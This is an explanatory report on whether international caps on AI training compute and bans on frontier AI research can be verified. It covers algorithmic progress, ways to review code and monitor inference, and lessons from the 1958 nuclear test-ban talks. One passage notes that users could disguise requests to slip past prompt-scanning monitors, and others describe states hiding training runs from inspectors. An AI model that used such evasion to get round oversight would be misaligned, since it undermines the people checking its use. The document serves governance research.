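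Anthropic's models show how much training after pretraining can add to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the evaluations used different settings. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed basing limits partly on loss. Kaplan warned in response that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

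A cap on total training compute would include reinforcement learning, but negotiators would have to decide which operations count. If they counted only weight updates, the cap could exclude the model's many attempts at each task, which make up most of the computation. If they also counted the attempts, the Verifier would have to distinguish them from ordinary inference for customers.

Ordinary inference uses enough computation to hide a great deal of such work. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it processes. A model with 100 billion weights would have used about 10^26 operations to process the 480 trillion tokens that Google handled in one month of 2025.

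A developer can also use one model's answers to train another, a technique called distillation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that this lets smaller models approach the performance of larger ones. A state could spend 10^26 operations generating and checking answers, then train a new model on the best of them with only 10^24. A cap that counted only the new model's training would miss 99% of the computation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because compute spent elsewhere may have contributed to those models' ability.

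Finished models can also perform better if they spend more computation on each question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute. It also made the models much more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

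### Would a cap also slow the algorithms?

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The strongest evidence that this progress depends on compute comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small language models with and without important innovations from that period. Most of the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total.

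The largest gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, introduced in 2017. This gain grew with the size of the run, from about 8 times greater efficiency at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute of typical 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain was roughly 350 times. At 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress combined may have improved efficiency only about 20 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress", partly because researchers may not notice a valuable method until they try it at scale.

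This is less reassuring under the caps in the draft treaties. Even the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times the compute at which the study calculates the 350-fold gain, so a state could keep using improvements of that kind and would lose only those that need runs larger than the cap allows. The study's own models had at most 29 million weights, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

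*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two cases in a simple model. Economists often treat capability as A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms can always make up for less compute. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until compute grows. A fixed cap on compute would eventually stop progress in the second case but not in the first. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

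*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion after examining 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit on total compute equal to what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at half speed can perform that much computation in about three days, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report a run of that size. The two studies are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much they improve efficiency. The half that needs little compute could provide much less than half of the benefit.

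A cap on individual runs also does not limit how many smaller experiments a company performs. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's computing bill, including infrastructure, at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 cost $3 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of that bill. Much of the rest would go to serving customers, but a company could also run thousands of experiments, each well below the cap.

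Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, therefore favours restricting the compute used for research. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because Anthropic would also have had reason to give its more productive researchers more chips. One of the models Tadepalli uses makes the rate of progress proportional to

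L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. According to this formula, cutting K by 90% would slow progress to about 35% of its previous pace. A company could regain its old pace with 6.6 times as much labour, which AI agents might supply if it had enough chips to run them. To enforce such a limit, the Verifier would have to separate experiments from other work on every monitored chip.

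### Lowering the cap and covering inference

The simplest response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues let the parties to their draft treaty change its thresholds, and expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be already more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the parties would have to lower that cap to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years to offset the gains. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could complete a training run of that size in about six weeks.

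The parties would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving. If they used Ho and colleagues' full range, the right ceiling after two years could be anywhere from 4 × 10^20 to 10^24. Testing new models could show whether capability was still rising, but only for models that states submitted. According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible at some point if progress does not slow, for example once a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

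A treaty could also restrict inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher's 2026 workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, considers software that scans prompts and answers for forbidden research, and chips that run only approved models. Users might disguise their requests to get past the scanner. The closest precedent for the chips is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record. Because inference needs relatively few chips, either method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all chips.

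### Checking a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mainly examines how states could check research bans like those in the MIRI draft, and lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. A few, such as education for researchers, support compliance but don't verify it.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants | Research needs few chips and has little else that outsiders can see |
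| Declared developers | 12 | AI tools that review code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must confirm that developers submit all their work |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, monitoring inference | Methods need more research and cover only monitored chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms | Delays a secret project but cannot show that it has stopped |

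States could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews and traditional intelligence gathering fairly easily. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the best ways to find secret projects, while automated code review and inference monitoring would work best at declared companies. Methods for verifying how chips are used need much more development.

Looking for unfamiliar methods in the code of large training runs seems especially useful. A state might secretly discover a better algorithm on a few chips but want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Inspectors could not prevent the discovery, but they could stop the state from using the algorithm on that cluster. The check would fail if the state also had a large secret data centre.

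Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and describes clusters of about eight H100s as "effectively undetectable". Inspectors can also watch people, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Watching them would help less if AI systems took over the research.

A ban could still slow research without catching every violation, because most companies and researchers obey the law. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed to a tenth of its pace, a sixfold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead of one, and it would be about 26 years before a 10^24 run could match one of today's 10^26 runs. If AI agents replaced the missing researchers, these gains could come much sooner.

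Scher does not try to decide which research a treaty should ban, and is uncertain how easily states could verify a ban. Negotiators would have to define the banned research clearly enough for inspectors to recognise it, even though researchers often cannot predict which ideas will make models more capable.

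## What kind of evidence stands behind the word "feasible"?

Researchers who call a verification system feasible could mean any of four things:

- No known obstacle: nobody has found a law of physics or mathematics, or any other barrier, that rules the system out. "Verifiable in principle" often means no more than this.
- Complete design: someone has described every part and how the parts fit together, and no step depends on a future invention.
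- Working parts: engineers have built the parts and shown in a laboratory that each does its job.
- Tested system: skilled opponents have tried to cheat the whole system, and it caught them often enough.

A government that signs a treaty depends on the whole verification system. Even if each part works in a laboratory, the system can fail if an opponent attacks the connections between the parts.

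### What each study's conclusion amounts to

| Study | Closest meaning of "feasible" | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Complete design, apart from one component | A reliable test for false training transcripts |
| Wasil and colleagues | No known obstacle | A single design that combines the ten methods |
| Scher and Thiergart | Working parts for counting chips; no known obstacle to ruling out large training runs | Years of research on most methods |
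| Baker and colleagues | No known obstacle, with outline designs | Much of the technology, and attempts to break it |
| Harack and colleagues | Complete design in outline | Certainty that anyone can build the neutral data centre |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Draft design | A procedure for telling faults from cheating |
| Shih and colleagues | No known obstacle | Further research and testing of the less mature methods |

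Scher and Thiergart call verification "likely feasible" but write in the same paragraph that "the vast majority" of the approaches they describe are not ready. Both statements can be true because inspectors could start with the simplest methods, such as counting chips.

Baker and colleagues are more guarded, writing that states "could eventually verify" compliance and that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but leave other researchers to solve those problems "if possible".

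None of the seven conclusions amounts to a claim that a whole system has withstood a capable opponent.

### How the researchers reached their conclusions

Most of the studies rely heavily on reviews of earlier literature. Baker and colleagues started with papers they already knew, followed the citations, searched for relevant terms and added works that their interviewees mentioned. Such a review can show which ideas exist and what critics have said about them, but not whether the ideas work. A lack of published objections is weak evidence that an idea works when few people in the field have tried to find flaws. Baker and colleagues found only "a handful" of papers from 2023 to 2025 that explicitly studied the verification of frontier AI.

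They then assessed each mechanism against six criteria: the chance of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government, the rate of false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of installation, and cost. When they found a weakness, they changed the design and assessed it again. They stopped when further work "appeared to require a substantial research project of its own". A mechanism qualified for the main layers if it "at least plausibly" met the criteria for one part of the Verifier's task.

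Baker and colleagues call part of this process red teaming. The term usually means that one team attacks a real system another team built, but here the same researchers thought of both the attacks and the defences. This can expose bad ideas, and the researchers demoted 15 mechanisms to a supporting role because they were too limited or too easy to evade. But the remaining mechanisms have withstood only the attacks these researchers thought of, and the analysis did not extend to the hardest engineering.

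The 18 interviews provided an outside check. Baker and colleagues chose interviewees from their professional networks, researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and people whom earlier interviewees recommended. They asked interviewees to point out errors and missing mechanisms, or to answer narrow technical questions, such as how likely it was that Nvidia had implemented confidential computing securely on the H100. Specialists can catch mistakes this way, but they can also miss them. If each interviewee had an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there would be a 40% chance that none of the 18 noticed it.

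The interviewees had backgrounds in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, and experience in universities, industry and non-profits. Baker and colleagues do not mention experience in government or intelligence, whose staff may know most about how a state would attack such a system. Their research was also unclassified, which is one reason their list of selected research problems includes none on whistleblowing, interviews or espionage.

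Scher and Thiergart also reviewed the literature and talked to experts, then made what they call "rough feasibility estimates". Such estimates help funders decide what to start first, but they are hard to check. For example, Scher and Thiergart predicted that engineers could design and test a FlexHEG in less than two years, and two years later it was still only a proposal. This does not refute the estimate, because the two years would begin only when someone seriously undertook the work.

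Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND in August 2026, assumes that actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. In the model, as the cost falls, more actors want the capability, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number a control regime will tolerate. Such a model can also show which assumptions matter most, but not how often inspectors would find a hidden training run. Gan's model of a verified pause and the formula for the detection probability needed to deter cheating have the same limitation. Someone has to measure the real detection probability before a government can compare it with the formula's result.

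### Do the studies confirm one another?

The main studies share authors and borrow from one another. To rule out large training runs, Scher and Thiergart must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this argument "non-trivial" and refer readers to a forthcoming paper by Baker and colleagues. That paper, published in 2025, still listed some of the necessary tests as unsolved problems. Scher and Thiergart also consider limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips especially promising, an idea they take from a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and others. Kulp also co-wrote Baker and colleagues' report.

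Borrowing arguments is normal in a small field, and the studies disclose it. But several favourable conclusions that rely on the same untested argument should count for less than the same number of separate investigations, because they will all be wrong if the argument fails.

### The 1958 finding that a test ban could be monitored

Scientists have made a similar judgment before, with better evidence. In July and August 1958, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that it was "technically feasible" to establish "a workable and effective control system", subject to stated limitations, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

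The hardest task was telling underground tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Seismologists could therefore identify an earthquake if some stations clearly recorded an initial pull. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations to receive a strong enough signal from each event.

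The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account released by the CIA, Scoville recalls that the conference began by considering explosions of one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT). The first Western design needed about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. The Western delegation then suggested a minimum of five kilotons, and the two sides settled on 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. With roughly 30 specialists at each land station, the network would have employed about 5,000.

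The experts expected this network to identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, their report estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would still look like explosions of about that size. Inspectors would have to visit these sites. The finding that monitoring was feasible therefore depended on policy choices to accept a target five times less strict and to allow inspections.

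It also depended on very little data. Barth writes that the experts had to extrapolate from seismic measurements of a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

### How new tests changed the estimate

In October 1958 the United States set off seven more underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the results, which officials discussed on 30 December. The strongest part of the signal was only about 60% as large as the Rainier data had implied, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read beyond 2,000 kilometres. A group of seismologists concluded that what the Geneva experts had said about five kilotons would "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

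The estimate of the smallest explosion that the network could reliably identify had thus grown fourfold in about four months. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told the meeting that the network could still detect explosions almost as well as before, but that the problem was telling them from earthquakes. He said further tests might raise or lower the estimate.

Early in 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, reported in *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles* that American scientists seemed to agree completely that the Geneva system was inadequate. He wrote that they disagreed about whether engineers could improve it enough.

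A panel of scientists had already suggested improvements in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, from January 1959. The report describes a dense network of unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, with about 35 for each manned station. The panel also proposed using 100 seismometers at each manned station instead of ten, and placing instruments in deep holes. It urged the government to set up sample networks "without delay" to reveal problems of design and operation. But it explicitly left out the possibility that a state might muffle its explosions.

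The same panel examined muffling in March. A state could weaken the seismic waves by setting off a bomb in a cavity large enough to keep the blast from crushing the surrounding rock. According to *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, the panel concluded that this could reduce the signal tenfold or more. Preliminary theory suggested a factor of about 700. In that case, a network able to detect five kilotons could miss an explosion of 3,500 kilotons, although the panel thought the necessary hole would be very difficult to make. A more realistic cavity, for an explosion of about seven kilotons, would have a volume of one million cubic metres. A state might wash it out of a salt deposit in six months to a year for $4 million to $7 million.

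The panel did not know whether real rock would behave as the theory assumed, so it asked for experiments. President Eisenhower's science adviser, Killian, also concluded in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that without further tests it was "impossible" to give any firm estimate of how well the system would work underground.

More data did not settle the argument between the two governments. When American and Soviet scientists met again in late 1959, they drew opposite conclusions from the October explosions. Barth gives their formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

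American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but at one kiloton they differ by 0.55 in magnitude. The Soviet formula therefore gives seismic waves about 3.5 times larger for an explosion of that size. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the choice of formula greatly affected the size of the monitoring task. The Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviets at 3,000. Barth found that the scientists also divided along national lines over which instruments and measurements to trust.

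The Geneva experts had stronger evidence for their system than anyone now has for a complete system of AI verification. Their seismographs already existed, they had data from a real explosion, and official scientists from both sides had agreed on the design. But a few more explosions undermined their main number, and the first serious study of concealment weakened it further. Comparable surprises are likely when engineers move from testing a power detector on a single H200 to monitoring a data centre whose owner is trying to evade detection. This case shows how far first estimates can move when they rest on so little data, though a single case can't show that they are usually too optimistic.

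### The case for starting before the proof

In 1958 the Geneva experts were wrong about what their network could do, but seismologists eventually did better than the experts had promised. In 2026 the head of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests worldwide said its network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, according to Popular Science's *Area 51 just had 17 earthquakes in a single day*. That is a tenth of the Geneva target, although detecting an explosion is easier than proving what it was. Nuclear safeguards also improved after states had committed to them, largely because of failures such as the one in Iraq.

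Killian argued for beginning with a limited agreement. The United States could seek a ban on atmospheric tests and extend it to underground tests when adequate controls became available. The organisation monitoring the ban might do some of the research itself. Killian thought that no monitoring system would be perfect, and that such systems might at most make evasion "very costly and very uncertain". An early agreement would also give both sides experience of monitoring.

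Supporters of AI verification can add that demanding proof might prevent anyone from producing it. Realistic tests need data centres, specially built equipment and expert attackers, and few organisations will pay for these if governments show no interest in an agreement. Ordinary customers do not need such equipment because they can usually trust either the chipmaker or the cloud company. Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was being done in early 2025 on most of the problems they listed. They identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms after an announcement in 2025.

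US Defense Secretary Neil McElroy took the opposing view in January 1959, in a letter attached to Smith's memorandum in *Note From Smith to Gray*. He pointed out that the proposed improvements to the Geneva system were themselves largely theoretical and might have the same faults as the original estimates. They might also prove too expensive or politically unacceptable. He concluded that the United States "must not accept an inadequate system" in the hope of improving it later. He wanted a treaty that banned only underground tests above roughly 20 kilotons, with a threshold that would fall as better equipment came into use.

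A cap on training compute could follow the same plan, starting high and falling as the equipment proved reliable. But the plan suits nuclear tests better, because a one-kiloton explosion is as large today as it was in 1958, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the parties lowered the cap only as fast as their equipment allowed, algorithms might improve faster than the cap fell. The history of the test ban therefore supports funding the research and agreeing early on limits that states can already check, but it gives little support for relying on untested equipment to enforce a strict cap.

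### Pilots and attacks on whole systems

Baker and colleagues recommend that researchers first develop the equipment and run pilot programmes. Expert teams would then try to break the equipment, perhaps through intelligence agencies or in an international competition organised by NIST, the American standards agency. Manufacturers would produce it at scale only after that.

In one relevant pilot, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run safety evaluations using confidential computing. The pilot tested whether willing partners could examine a model without exposing their secrets to each other. It could not show whether the method would withstand a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

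The 2026 experiments on power measurements and exact re-execution tested individual methods. In a whole system, the Prover could also choose how to disguise its work, tamper with the sensors or move the work to undeclared chips.

In a trial of a whole verification system, an independent team would control a data centre and some unregistered chips, and try to hide a training run from inspectors. To show with 95% confidence that the system catches at least 90% of violations, Shavit's target, the inspectors would have to succeed in all of 29 trials, or in 45 of 46 if they missed one. Showing a 99% detection probability with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row.

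A government could afford the computing. If an H100 cost $3 an hour to rent and ran at half its peak speed, 29 runs of 10^24 FLOP would cost around $49 million. Finding suitable opponents would be harder. The calculation behind the 29 runs treats the trials as independent, but a team that discovers one reliable trick can use it every time. The result would also apply only to opponents as capable as the test team, and an intelligence agency with a secret way into the chips would have good reason not to reveal it in a trial.
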